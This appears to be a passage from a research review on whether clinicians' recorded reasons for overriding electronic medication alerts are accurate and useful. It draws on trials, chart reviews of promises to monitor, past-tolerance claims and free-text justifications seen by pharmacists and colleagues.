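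Careless and careful doctors could thus produce the same improvement in the data. To tell them apart, researchers could randomise clinicians to different forms and check the charts, for example to see whether INR tests followed "will monitor" more often with one form than the other. None of the three comparisons measured this. Checking is worthwhile because Slight and colleagues often found no sign of the monitoring that prescribers had promised.

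### Requiring a reason

In the Indianapolis trial of paper reminders, doctors who had to give an answer complied more often with advice about cancer screening. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested a similar requirement for drug orders. They randomised 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about prescribing warfarin with an NSAID, which raises the risk of bleeding. The control group had a commercial alert that required no response. The other group had a customised alert that required a response, which the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs nsaid customized alert*, describes as a "reason for override".

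Clinicians who had to respond refrained from reordering the drug after 114 of 464 alerts (25%), compared with 154 of 560 (28%) in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high when a response was required (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The trial found no benefit, but it could not rule out a moderate benefit or a considerable harm. It measured what clinicians ordered, not the quality of the reasons they gave.

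Strom's group also tested a much more demanding alert for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair in the earlier example. According to Penn Medicine, this "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. After 57.2% of alerts, clinicians did not reorder within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in a control group that relied on pharmacists to intervene.

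The effort of overriding may explain much of the difference between the two trials, but the trials also differed in their drugs and control groups, and a doctor can often find another antibiotic. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, points out that the stronger alert caused clinically important delays for four patients who needed immediate treatment. A hospital that makes overriding laborious so that clinicians decide more carefully will also obstruct some who are right to override.

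There is little evidence from other hospitals that requiring a reason changes prescriptions. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts. It counted advice as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription, not if they just promised to monitor. Requiring a reason was one of the most common variations on the standard pop-up alert, but only tailoring alerts to clinical roles, for example by sending some to pharmacists, appeared to increase acceptance. This is weak evidence against required reasons, because the review compared individual features by inspecting a plot of results from different hospitals.

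It is also unclear whether requiring a reason makes the reasons better or worse. The VA study allows a rough comparison, because the software required a reason for critical alerts but usually had no option to enter one for significant alerts. Prescribers gave a reason for 47% of critical alerts and 4% of significant ones. The pharmacists rated 43% of the reasons for critical alerts as useful, and 50% of those for significant alerts.

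But many of the reasons attached to significant alerts may not have been voluntary. When one ordering session produced several alerts and at least one was critical, the software prompted the prescriber for a single comment and attached it to all of them. A prescriber's reason for overriding a warfarin alert could therefore also appear beside a warning about two other drugs, where it might make no sense.

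None of these studies removed an existing requirement to give a reason and measured how the recorded reasons changed. A hospital that already collects reasons could test this fairly easily. Fewer overrides would probably have a recorded reason, but that might not matter if most of the missing entries would have been spaces or automatic clicks. The hospital would need to compare the accuracy of the reasons recorded before and after the change.

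### Order and length of the list

There is very little evidence on whether the order of the options affects which one clinicians choose. Wright and colleagues suspected, but could not show, that many users pick the top item. Dekarske and colleagues included list position among their secondary outcomes, but their abstract does not report a result for it. Clinicians may also choose the first option often because designers put the most useful reason at the top. A test could show different clinicians the same options in different orders and compare their choices.

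Usability research has found problems with the layout of these forms but has not measured such an effect. In *Utilizing a Human–Computer Interaction Approach to Evaluate the Design*, a study of alerts about how patients' genes affect their response to drugs, participants found the order of the reasons confusing and were unsure what to write in the comment field after picking one. One participant could not see why anything more was needed after selecting "Will adjust dose". A pharmacist would need to know the new dose, but the form evidently did not make that clear.

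Hospitals' lists of override reasons vary widely in length, but none of the experiments compared a short list with a long one for the same alert. A short list may force clinicians to choose a reason that only roughly fits, while a long one may put the right reason below the visible part of the screen.

One participant in the usability study suggested the simpler change of hiding the reason field unless the clinician decides to keep the drug. Another ignored the field after choosing a different treatment, since there was no longer an override to explain.

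## Chart reviews that check recorded reasons against the patient's record

Checking whether a recorded reason is true requires reading the patient's record. Researchers have reviewed records for samples of up to a few hundred overrides, and several of these samples came from the Boston network where Slight and colleagues worked. Most of these researchers mainly wanted to know whether the overrides were clinically right, and some never checked the reasons.

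### How reviewers judge an override

Reading charts is slow, so researchers review only a sample of overrides. They may draw overrides at random, focus on the prescribers who override most, or take only those with a particular recorded reason. Before judging the sample, they write down criteria for an appropriate override. For an allergy alert, an override might count as inappropriate if the patient once had an immune reaction to the drug and has not taken it safely since. Two reviewers, often a pharmacist and a physician, apply the criteria separately, and a third person settles their disagreements.

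Researchers usually report how well the reviewers agreed as a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, the intensive care study, the two reviewers agreed 94% of the time, and the final verdict was "appropriate" for about 66% of overrides. Two reviewers who each gave that verdict at random 66% of the time would agree on about 55% of cases (0.66² + 0.34²). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.87, which researchers generally regard as excellent.

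A high kappa shows that two reviewers applied the same criteria the same way, but the criteria may still be too strict or too lenient. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, yet the share of interaction overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. The range is probably this wide partly because research teams disagree about what makes an override appropriate, though hospitals also differ in their alerts and patients.

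Reviewers can judge an override without a recorded reason. Park's *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a review of 382 alert cases in a Seoul emergency department, where the software shows warnings but does not ask physicians why they ignore them. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged the physician's response appropriate in 353 cases (92%), although only 28 alerts (7%) suited the patient's condition. The team chose alerts that physicians often overrode and excluded drug-interaction alerts, so these rates do not describe the whole system. It also added a "nondecidable" category because, without a recorded reason, the chart might not show whether the physician was right.

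### "Inaccurate warning" in intensive care

The intensive care study is the most detailed review of a single override reason. Between June and November 2016, clinicians could override an alert without explanation or choose one of up to six coded reasons, depending on the alert. One reason was "Inaccurate warning," which would give the hospital a list of alerts to repair if clinicians used it truthfully. Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts chose it, 268 times in all, and 19 of those 22 were residents.

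A clinical pharmacist and a research assistant reviewed the 93 of these overrides that concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions. The counts below are from the study, and the exact binomial confidence intervals are calculated from them.

| Alert type | Reviewed | Appropriate | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 | 83% | 70% to 93% |
| Dose | 30 | 21 | 70% | 51% to 85% |
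| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 22% |
| All three | 93 | 61 | 66% | 55% to 75% |

The pooled 66% combines alert types with different rates, so it depends on how many overrides of each type were in the sample. If the sample had contained equal numbers of each type, with each type's rate unchanged, the pooled figure would have been 51%. A hospital that relied on the pooled figure would trust "Inaccurate warning" too little on allergy alerts and far too much on interaction alerts.

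The sample of interaction alerts is small. Even if one in five overrides of these alerts were appropriate, a sample of 15 would contain no appropriate overrides about 4% of the time. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat every override as independent, though one resident chose the reason 24 times.

The criteria made it likely that reviewers would judge few overrides of interaction alerts appropriate. They counted an override as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at risk of the harm named in the alert, however rare that harm was. The researchers acknowledge that few interaction alerts could have qualified as inaccurate under this rule. They give the example of a warning about combining the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with an antacid when the patient receives the antibiotic through a vein. That warning would be inaccurate because the antacid interferes only with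 absorption from the gut.

Most of the 15 alerts warned of heart rhythm disturbances, for example with methadone and the anti-nausea drug ondansetron. The researchers suggest that clinicians may consider such warnings inaccurate because intensive care units monitor patients so closely. If so, "Inaccurate warning" described the alert wrongly, but it may have been a fair complaint that the alert was unhelpful in that setting.

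The reviewers judged whether each override was appropriate. In this study, that was close to checking whether the recorded reason was accurate, because an override usually counted as appropriate when the alert was wrong about the patient. But an override could be appropriate even if the recorded reason was imprecise. In 30 of the 40 appropriate allergy overrides, the patient had already tolerated the drug. The software had correctly matched the order to an outdated entry on the allergy list, so another reason in the system, "Patient tolerated before", would have been more precise.

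Only five of the 40 false alarms involved a faulty match between ingredients. In one, the record listed an allergy to heparin in saline, and the software flagged potassium chloride because it also came in saline. Clinicians corrected only one of the allergy entries during the patient's stay in intensive care, so most of these false alarms could recur.

The researchers argue that clinicians chose "Inaccurate warning" deliberately. Even the heaviest user chose it for only 39% of their overrides, and the five heaviest users also chose many other reasons. This makes it unlikely that anyone used it as a default, but a clinician who picked reasons at random would also choose each one less than half the time.

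Differences between alert types better support the argument. Clinicians chose the reason for 3.1% of allergy alerts but only 0.4% of dose and interaction alerts, and in the sample it was most often correct for allergy alerts. Random clicking would not easily produce that pattern, although the list of reasons varied somewhat by alert type.

A stronger test would compare these overrides with overrides from the same units that were given other reasons. If clinicians can pick out faulty alerts, reviewers should find the overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" appropriate more often than the others. The researchers did not make this comparison, and they describe their results for dose and allergy alerts as consistent with earlier studies of overrides in general. The hospital might therefore have learned almost as much about its allergy alerts by reviewing a random sample of overrides.

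### Promises to monitor and adjust

Slight and colleagues tested the reasons more directly. From 14,966 overrides in three years, they randomly chose eight by each of the 62 frequent overriders, for a sample of 496. A physician and a pharmacist first classed 158 of these as inappropriate. The most common dangers were a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 overrides), a toxic excess of the chemical messenger serotonin (serotonin syndrome, 34), and harm to the heart (26). For the other 338, a pharmacist read the charts to see whether the prescribers had done what they said. A physician independently read 80 of those charts, and the kappa for agreement between the two reviewers was 0.84.

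Prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" for 218 of the 496 overrides (44%), "will adjust dose as recommended" for 84 and "patient has already tolerated combination" for 78. In four of the 18 explanations they typed after choosing "other", prescribers wrote that the patient no longer took one of the drugs, which suggests the medication list was out of date. In three, they wrote that they had told the patient not to take the drugs together.

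The reviewers used a different test for each reason:

| Recorded reason | Checked | What counted as confirmation | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor | 121 | a test ordered within a set period | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose | 35 | the dose changed as advised; if the alert gave no dose, monitoring and any change it called for | 21 (60%) |
| Already tolerated | 78 | five half-lives of the newer drug had passed | 63 (81%) |
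| Other, unexplained | 80 | a possible reason somewhere in the notes | 70 (88%) |

Slight and colleagues report that prescribers took the "desired action" in 214 of the 338 cases, or 63%. That figure includes the 70 unexplained overrides in which prescribers had promised nothing and the reviewers found a possible reason themselves. For the two promises alone, the figure is 64 of 156, or 41%.

Short deadlines do not explain the low figure for monitoring. The reviewers allowed three days for a methotrexate test and one week for tacrolimus, a transplant drug, but 12 weeks for lithium and for creatine kinase, a sign of muscle damage. The creatine kinase deadline matters because simvastatin, which can damage muscle, was involved in 102 of the 496 alerts. The software does not fully explain the low figure either, because the Boston alert already let clinicians order follow-up tests immediately,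 as Wright and colleagues recommend.

The 36% could still be too low or too high as a measure of how often clinicians did the monitoring they promised. A doctor who phoned a patient taking simvastatin to ask about muscle pain was monitoring, but would fail a criterion that required a test. A routine test ordered for another purpose, however, could count as the promised monitoring.

The figure also excludes the other 97 "will monitor" overrides, which the first-stage panel had classed as inappropriate. Nobody checked whether the monitoring took place in those cases. Prescribers may have watched those patients more closely because the combinations were more dangerous, or they may have been just as likely to forget.

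The panel's classification of the overrides depended partly on the recorded reasons. If the prescriber had chosen "already tolerated", "no reasonable alternatives" or "other", the record went on to detailed review. According to the published counts, all 78 "already tolerated" overrides and all 80 unexplained ones were among the 338 that the researchers call appropriate. A prescriber who promised to monitor a dangerous combination could therefore fail the first stage, while one who clicked "other" for the same combination would pass. This makes the overall appropriateness rate of 68% hard to interpret as a measure of clinical justification, and the study cannot show which reasons go with better decisions.

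Staff physicians, who were more experienced, met the reviewers' criteria in about 47% of their overrides, compared with about 75% for other prescribers. Part of that gap may come from the mix of reasons, since prescribers who chose "other" were much more likely to meet the criteria than those who said they would order a test. The gap still suggests that junior doctors' inexperience is not the main reason prescribers fail to do what they said they would.

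### Past tolerance and kidney function

The abstract of the Boston study says of the 78 claims of past tolerance that there was "no evidence to confirm this", but in the results 63 of them met the reviewers' test. The test was based on a drug's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it. After five half-lives of regular doses, the level in the blood is close to its maximum. The reviewers had therefore confirmed that these patients had taken both drugs long enough for an interaction to develop, but not that the combination had caused no harm, which is what "tolerated" means.

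*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined a similar claim in the same practices over the same three years. The alerts appeared when a prescriber ordered a drug that needed a lower dose or a substitute because the patient's kidneys were clearing drugs slowly. The reviewers examined the six-month trend in kidney function, then searched the notes and test results for evidence behind the recorded reason, then checked whether the prescriber had monitored the patient or tried another drug. They judged only 85 of 289 overrides (29%) appropriate, with a kappa of 0.93.

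Cho and colleagues broke the results down by reason for 250 of these overrides, by physicians and nurse practitioners. Prescribers most often chose "patient has tolerated this drug in the past" (180 overrides), and reviewers considered 58 of those overrides appropriate (32%). This figure is not directly comparable with the 81% for "already tolerated" in the interaction study, because reviewers of the kidney alerts judged whether the prescription was justified, while reviewers of the interaction alerts judged whether enough time had passed to support the claim.

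Many of the claims about the kidney drugs may have been true, because about four fifths of the prescriptions were renewals, so most of the patients had taken the drug before. But a patient can tolerate metformin, a diabetes drug, for years and then become unable to clear it safely as their kidneys decline. An override could then be a mistake even if the prescriber's reason was accurate.

Reviewers also judged some overrides appropriate on grounds other than the recorded reason. Prescribers chose "new evidence supports therapy of this type" 20 times, and the reviewers judged eight of those overrides appropriate because the patient's kidney function was close to the threshold, or because the prescriber had first tried a substitute or started with the lowest dose. None of these grounds involves new evidence about the treatment, so the reviewers' judgements do not confirm the recorded reason.

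### Inpatient overrides by alert type

In a broader study at a 793-bed teaching hospital, Nanji, Seger, Slight and colleagues (2018) found that clinicians overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate drug alerts over three years. AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), reports nearly 340,000 overrides and says the results may apply less well elsewhere because the hospital used an older, home-built system.

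About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but the rate varied widely by alert type. It was 98% for duplicate drugs, 96.5% for allergies, 82.5% for formulary substitutions, 26% for suggestions to replace a drug because of the patient's age, and 2% for those based on kidney function.

Nanji and colleagues also set out to assess the reasons, but these rates don't measure whether the recorded reasons were true. The rates do show that researchers need to compare reasons within one type of alert. If clinicians use "patient tolerated before" mostly for allergy alerts and "will monitor" mostly for kidney alerts, the first reason will seem to go with much better decisions, even if nobody reads the list of reasons before clicking.

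In *The frequency of inappropriate nonformulary medication alert overrides in the inpatient setting* (Her, Amato and colleagues, 2016), two pharmacists reviewed 206 overrides of alerts about drugs outside the hospital's preferred list. Overrides with the reason left blank were more often inappropriate than those with a reason.

This is some evidence that recorded reasons are informative, since a clinician with good grounds for an override has something to write. But the reasons could also have affected the verdicts, because a pharmacist who reads a plausible explanation knows what to look for in the chart and may be more inclined to approve the override. Hiding the reasons from one of the two reviewers would show how much they affect the verdicts.

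### Exceptions to quality measures

Recorded reasons seem more reliable when they state a medical fact about the patient. Persell and colleagues at Northwestern University studied alerts based on 16 quality measures, which are standards of care for conditions such as diabetes or for preventive services such as screening. A physician who did not follow the recommendation could record a medical exception, a reason the standard did not suit that patient. A panel of peers then judged whether the exception was sound.

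Physicians recorded 650 exceptions in seven months, according to Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010). They gave no medical reason for 36 of them. A panel judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. Because the exception is itself the stated reason, the panel judged the reason more directly than reviewers who decide only whether an override was safe.

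As in the intensive care study, the pooled rate combines groups with different rates. According to the counts in the news report Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, 336 of the 614 exceptions concerned preventive services, and the panel accepted all but two of them. For heart disease, heart failure and diabetes together, it accepted 241 of 278, or 87%. The rate for diabetes alone was about 81%. These rates are still far higher than the rate at which clinicians in Boston did what they had promised.

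In 78 of the exceptions, the physician recorded that the patient did not have the diagnosis that had triggered the alert. The reviewers seem to have disagreed with eight of these and been unsure about two. Such entries are useful to the hospital even when they are wrong, because they show that either the diagnosis list or the physician's belief needs correcting.

The review also changed some patients' treatment. Physicians changed their management in eight of the 19 cases where the panel told them an exception was inappropriate, and in two more after feedback on uncertain exceptions. Each review took less than five minutes, but the panel needed 65 reviews for each change in care. A hospital could reduce that work by not reviewing exceptions for preventive services, where the panel found almost nothing to correct.

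Several things may explain why these reasons held up better than those in Boston. A medical exception describes the patient's present condition, so it does not depend on the physician remembering to do something later. The panel also asked whether the exception was medically sound, which is an easier standard to meet than whether a particular test appeared within three weeks. Physicians may also take more care with an entry if colleagues will review it.

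Financial incentives could encourage doctors to record unjustified exceptions if those exceptions improve their scores. Global Family Doctor warns in its summary that the results might differ where such incentives are in place. In 2008, Contemporary Pediatrics reported that Doran and colleagues had analyzed 8,105 family practices in England that could exclude patients from the figures used to calculate their performance pay. They found that practices rarely excluded patients to disguise missed targets. Practice-level data can reveal suspicious patterns, but they cannot show whether the reason for a particular exclusion was true.

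### Test results entered to get past an alert

A laboratory value is easier to check than a reason. In *Examining clinical decision support integrity*, Gupta and Raja (2014) compared the test results that emergency clinicians entered when ordering CT scans with the results the laboratory had reported. The scans were for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If the patient's symptoms and history suggested a low risk, the ordering software prompted clinicians for the result of a D-dimer blood test. The order could proceed if they entered a raised result, but the software displayed advice against the scan if they entered a normal one.

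Clinicians entered the test result accurately for 1,175 of 1,296 patients (91%). In 55 of the other 121 cases, the error prevented an alert. Ridley reports in *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software* that clinicians had entered a normal result as elevated in 15 of these cases, and in 40 had said that nobody had ordered the test when a normal result existed. They later cancelled 21 of the 55 scans, and none of the 34 patients who were scanned had an embolism.

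The headline of Ridley's article overstates the evidence. Gupta told Ridley that the study could not assess motives, so the 55 errors may include both accidental and deliberate ones. The errors make up 4.2% of all orders, but many clinicians in the sample had nothing to gain from a false entry because the patient was at high risk or the result was raised. The error rate among clinicians with a low-risk patient and a normal result must be higher than 4.2%, though neither account gives the number of such patients.

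Even so, most of the entries were correct, and Gupta and Raja's team suggests that accuracy for data typed by clinicians may have a natural limit of about 90% to 95%. Override reasons are unlikely to be that accurate, because a reason such as "benefit outweighs risk" has no single correct value that the clinician can copy from a screen, as a D-dimer result does. The researchers also recommend that the software fill in results from the health record. Hospitals could do the same for some override reasons, for example by retrieving when the patient last took both drugs.

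### Why the chart may not settle the question

Reviewers see only what somebody wrote down or ordered. A doctor may know from a conversation that a patient has taken two drugs together for years under another hospital's care, while the local medication list shows only one of them. In the warfarin example, the doctor might call the patient's anticoagulation clinic and agree on a date for the INR test. If the clinic uses a separate record system, a reviewer will find neither the call nor the result, and the promised test will appear not to have been done.

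Cho and colleagues sometimes could not find evidence in the chart for claims of past tolerance, both in overrides they judged appropriate and in those they judged inappropriate. The intensive care researchers also note that they may have missed factors the clinician had considered, which an interview at the time could have uncovered.

Abraham, Kannampallil and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons for computerised provider order entry (CPOE)-based inpatient medication ordering errors*, examined 101 orders that clinicians had voided, or withdrawn as mistakes. The software asked for a reason at the time, and the researchers later interviewed the clinicians and reviewed the charts. Taking the chart-based reason as correct, they found that the reason entered in the software was right in 70% of cases and the reason given in the interview was right in 86%.

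The difference suggests that clinicians often knew more than the menu captured, although voiding an order is not the same as overriding an alert. Pharmacists had voided nearly half of the mistaken orders, so the person choosing a reason was often not the one who had made the mistake. The interviews also came before the chart reviews, so if the same researchers did both, what clinicians told them may have influenced how they read the charts, which would make the interviews look more accurate than they were.

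Chart review can also make a reason look better than it was, because a reviewer who searches a long record for something that would justify an order will often find it. In the Boston study, the reviewers found a possible explanation for 70 of the 80 overrides marked "other" without comment, and in 47 of them the patient had previously been prescribed both drugs. The prescriber may have remembered this, or may have clicked "other" without reading the alert.

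A missing entry is stronger evidence against some reasons than others. If a doctor promises a blood test that only the hospital's own laboratory performs, and no order appears for months, the promise was almost certainly broken. If the doctor writes that a consultant advised the drug, a missing note proves little, because clinicians often give such advice by telephone. A judgment that "benefit outweighs risk" may leave no other entry in the record.

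Reviewers could record this uncertainty by sorting reasons into confirmed, contradicted and unsupported, much as the Seoul team allowed for cases it could not decide. Slight and colleagues used only two categories, so their count of 78 unconfirmed promises to monitor does not separate patients whom nobody monitored from patients whose monitoring left no order in the chart.

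## What clinicians type in free-text fields

A typed reason can include details that no menu offers, such as the date of a planned blood test or the name of a drug that failed. How much those details help depends on the next reader, who may be a pharmacist deciding whether to dispense the prescribed drug or a colleague seeing the patient next month. Neither is likely to search the whole record as a chart reviewer would, so the comment has to make sense mostly on its own.

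### What the pharmacist receives

In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues judged typed reasons from the pharmacist's point of view. At the six VA centres, the prescriber's comment went to the pharmacy with the order, and a pharmacist reviewed both before dispensing. The data covered July 2003 to June 2004, but one centre supplied only six months. After merging identical comments about the same pair of drugs, the researchers had 15,848 entries to sort.

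Two raters judged from the words alone whether each entry was useful. An entry counted as useful only if it showed signs of both awareness and precautions. The raters' kappa was only 0.42 in the first round, but their agreement on usefulness eventually reached 0.86. A pharmacist checking an order usually has to interpret the entry alone.

| What the prescriber typed | Overrides | Useful to the pharmacist? |
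|---|---|---|
| The patient has been taking the combination | 13,246 | Only if the comment said there had been no problems |
| Aware of the interaction, with no explanation | 8,380 | No |
| Will monitor | 7,497 | Yes |
| A clinical justification without scientific support | 6,020 | No |
| Something outside the other categories | 3,274 | Sometimes |
| The route makes an interaction unlikely, as with a skin cream | 3,267 | Yes |
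| Will act, for example by changing the dose | 3,147 | Yes |
| This patient is not at risk, for example because of the dose or timing | 1,495 | Sometimes |
| Irrelevant, sarcastic or incomprehensible text | 1,001 | No |
| A specialist recommended one of the drugs | 941 | No |
| The patient no longer takes one of the drugs | 717 | Yes |
| The prescription is a refill | 669 | No |
| The patient will take one drug only briefly | 521 | Depends on the drug |

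These counts add up to about 9% more than the 45,865 overrides that had a comment, presumably because some comments fitted two categories.

Many comments were probably true but did not answer the pharmacist's question. "Taking for gout" explains why the patient needs a drug, but not why it is safe to combine with the other one. A note about a refill covers only one of the two drugs. When a specialist had recommended a drug, the raters wanted to know whether the specialist knew about the other drug. They would probably have found the similar explanations that Slight and colleagues collected in Boston inadequate too.

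Comments in the largest category said that the patient already took both drugs. About half of these added that the patient had tolerated them, and the rest left the pharmacist to phone and ask. In the warfarin example, "on both before" would pass only if the clinician added something like "INR stable".

A comment rated useful could still be inaccurate. The VA researchers counted "will monitor" as useful, but the Boston charts often showed no sign that the monitoring took place. The VA researchers had no patient records, so they could not check whether prescribers followed through. Under their standard, a "will monitor" typed out of habit also rates higher than an accurate "taking for gout".

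Prescribers' wording varied between the six centres. They promised monitoring in 5.7% of overrides at one centre and 0.5% at another. They wrote only that they were aware in 0.5% to 6.3% of overrides, depending on the centre. The centres may have treated different patients, but prescribers may also have picked up stock phrases from colleagues.

### How few comments were useful

The paper's figures for blank comments do not agree with each other. According to the text, 72% of the alerts were critical and 28% were significant, the less serious level. Prescribers gave no reason for 53% of the critical alerts and 96% of the significant ones. Together these figures imply that 65% of all overrides had no reason:

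0.72 × 53% + 0.28 × 96% = 65%

But the paper also counts 246,025 overrides without a reason out of 291,890, which is 84%. Swapping the two shares gives the right answer:

0.28 × 53% + 0.72 × 96% = 84%

The paper therefore probably reversed the shares, and most of the alerts were significant ones, for which the software usually offered no comment field. If so, only about 7% of all overrides gave the pharmacist a useful comment, rather than the 15% implied by the published shares. The paper's conclusion also wrongly states that prescribers provided a reason for 53% of critical alerts, when 53% is the share they left blank.

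When a comment is missing or unclear, the pharmacist can call the prescriber. *Impact of Early Electronic Prescribing on Pharmacists' Clarification Calls*, a study of four community pharmacies in Newfoundland, found that a call about a prescription took 9.1 minutes on average. At that rate, calling about every VA override without a useful comment would have taken about 41,000 hours, or a year's work for some 20 pharmacists. This estimate is rough because the Newfoundland calls concerned prescriptions in general, but it explains why pharmacists do not call about every alert. Grizzle and colleagues suspect that pharmacists let many interactions through because they are afraid of "crying wolf", though their study did not track what pharmacists did.

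Prescribers may not have thought of the comment as a message. Grizzle and colleagues suggest that some saw the alert as a private decision aid, and that others relied on colleagues to look in the patient's record. Outside the VA, often no one at an outpatient pharmacy would read the comment, according to Wright and colleagues, who cite *Alert override reasons: a failure to communicate* (Chused, Kuperman and Stetson, 2008).

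### Justifications that colleagues can see

Clinicians might write more helpful comments if they knew that somebody would read them. Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, examined alerts that put this idea into practice. Between January and November 2019, doctors at three primary care clinics in Chicago took part in pilot studies of alerts about three kinds of order:

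- opioid painkillers;
- risky drugs and drug combinations for older adults;
- tests that older patients often do not need, namely the PSA blood test for prostate cancer in men aged 76 or over, and urine tests in women aged 65 or over with nonspecific symptoms.

A doctor who saw one of these alerts could cancel the order or keep it and type a justification. The software added the text to the visit report, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor typed nothing, the software inserted a sentence saying that no justification was given. The designers hoped that the extra step would make doctors reconsider, and that doctors would not want colleagues to see a weak excuse. Alerts of this type had already reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections.

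Doctors typed a justification in 64% of the visits. In the rest, they gave none, even though the software then added a note saying so to the record, where colleagues could see it. They justified 76% of the opioid alerts, 42% of the alerts about risky drugs and 21% of the alerts about tests.

The 560 justifications came from 50 clinicians and ranged from 2 to 224 characters, with an average of 28.7, about the length of "pain not responsive to nsaids". Brown and colleagues sorted them into three main themes. Some gave a diagnosis or symptom. Others gave the clinical context, for example that the patient needed only a short supply, had taken the drug for years or had already tried alternatives. Others recorded a discussion with the patient, such as "risk and benefits discussed". Very few entries seemed to address the patient, although doctors in the pilot on risky drugs could include the text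 in the patient's visit summary.

Three physicians then scored each justification from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 meant that it was probably clinically appropriate, 4 to 6 that they were uncertain, and 7 to 9 that it was probably inappropriate. They had to discuss 391 of the justifications (70%) to agree on a category. The table below combines the paper's five groups of orders into three.

| Subject of the alert | Justifications | Appropriate | Uncertain | Inappropriate |
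|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | 331 | 71 (21%) | 252 (76%) | 8 (2%) |
| Risky drugs in older adults | 191 | 66 (35%) | 114 (60%) | 11 (6%) |
| Tests in older adults | 38 | 23 (61%) | 2 (5%) | 13 (34%) |
| All | 560 | 160 (29%) | 368 (66%) | 32 (6%) |

The subtotals in the paper's text add up to 562, and the bottom row of its table adds up to 579. The individual rows add up to 560, the number in the abstract, so the small errors are probably in the totals. They hardly affect the published result of 29% appropriate, 65% uncertain and 6% inappropriate.

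The physicians were uncertain about only two of the 38 justifications for tests, compared with 366 of the 522 for drugs. One likely explanation is that a few words can settle whether a test is needed. "Suprapubic tenderness and urgency" describes typical symptoms of a bladder infection, so a urine test makes sense. To judge an opioid prescription, a reader also needs to know the dose, how long the patient will take it and what else the patient has tried. Few doctors fit all that into 29 characters. However, the 38 justifications for tests are a small sample, written by at most 14 doctors.

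The 66% describes the comments, not how often the prescribing was doubtful. The physicians saw only the typed text, while a colleague opening the visit report could also read the doctor's notes.

### What makes a justification checkable

One doctor justified a risky drug for an older patient with the word "anxiety". A colleague could confirm from the chart that the patient had anxiety and still not know whether the doctor had considered the danger or tried a safer treatment. Like "taking for gout", the entry gives the drug's purpose but leaves out the risk that set off the alert.

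A longer entry for an opioid was far more informative. The doctor wrote that the patient was already using acetaminophen and aspirin, added "Cannot use nsaids b/c of renal disease", and planned a short course until an evaluation. A colleague could check almost every part of this:

| Claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| The patient already takes other painkillers | The medication list, or the patient |
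| Kidney disease rules out NSAIDs | Kidney function tests and the diagnosis list |
| The course is short | The number of tablets and any later prescriptions |
| An evaluation will follow | Referrals and appointments |

If one of these claims were false, the record would probably show it. The claims also address the alert by explaining why the usual alternatives were unsuitable and how the doctor planned to limit the patient's exposure to the drug.

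A short entry can still be checkable. "5 tabs for acute pain" is shorter than the average entry, but a pharmacist can compare the number with the prescription. "Has tried 4 other therapies" is longer but harder to check because it doesn't name the therapies. "Benefits outweigh risk" contains nothing a reader can look up. "Discussed" refers to a conversation that may not be recorded anywhere else, and it omits what the doctor and patient talked about.

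Brown and colleagues did not compare the justifications with charts, so nobody knows whether the detailed ones were more often true. A doctor could type a specific falsehood, but that would be riskier than typing "anxiety", especially where colleagues can see the entry.

### Comments on a blood pressure alert

Doctors who overrode the kidney disease alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* also had to give what its designers called an accountable justification, but they chose it from a list and could add a comment. Samal, Chen and colleagues studied the alert's use in 15 primary care clinics from February 2021. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it before continuing.

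Doctors typed 98 comments but chose "other" only 81 times, so some comments must have accompanied a coded reason or a request for a later reminder. This suggests the codes did not fully express what those doctors wanted to record. Two of the researchers grouped the comments by whether the alert had given the right information to the right person, in the right form and at the right time. The published table has examples for each group but no counts, so it does not show which complaint was most common.

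Several doctors disagreed with the recommendation, for example by disputing the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease ("Does not have CKD") or the high blood pressure ("home BP excellent"). Either comment would help the next doctor, who could check the laboratory results or ask for the home readings. It would also help the team that maintains the alert, since comments can reveal faulty alerts.

Comments in which clinicians passed responsibility to somebody else were less helpful. "Not PCP" means that the doctor who saw the alert was not the patient's primary care physician, but it doesn't identify who is. "Labile BP, managed by specialists" at least suggests where to ask. Neither comment shows that the responsible doctor ever saw the recommendation.

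The comment "angioedema to ACE!" probably had the most serious consequences for the next prescriber. Angioedema is swelling that can block the airway, and ACE inhibitors are the class of blood pressure drug that the alert proposed for many patients. If the allergy list already included a reaction to ACE inhibitors, the software proposed a drug from another class, so either the reaction was missing from the list or the doctor considered the alternative unsafe too. If the reaction was missing, typing it into the alert would not have added it to the list, and the next doctor could get the same dangerous suggestion.

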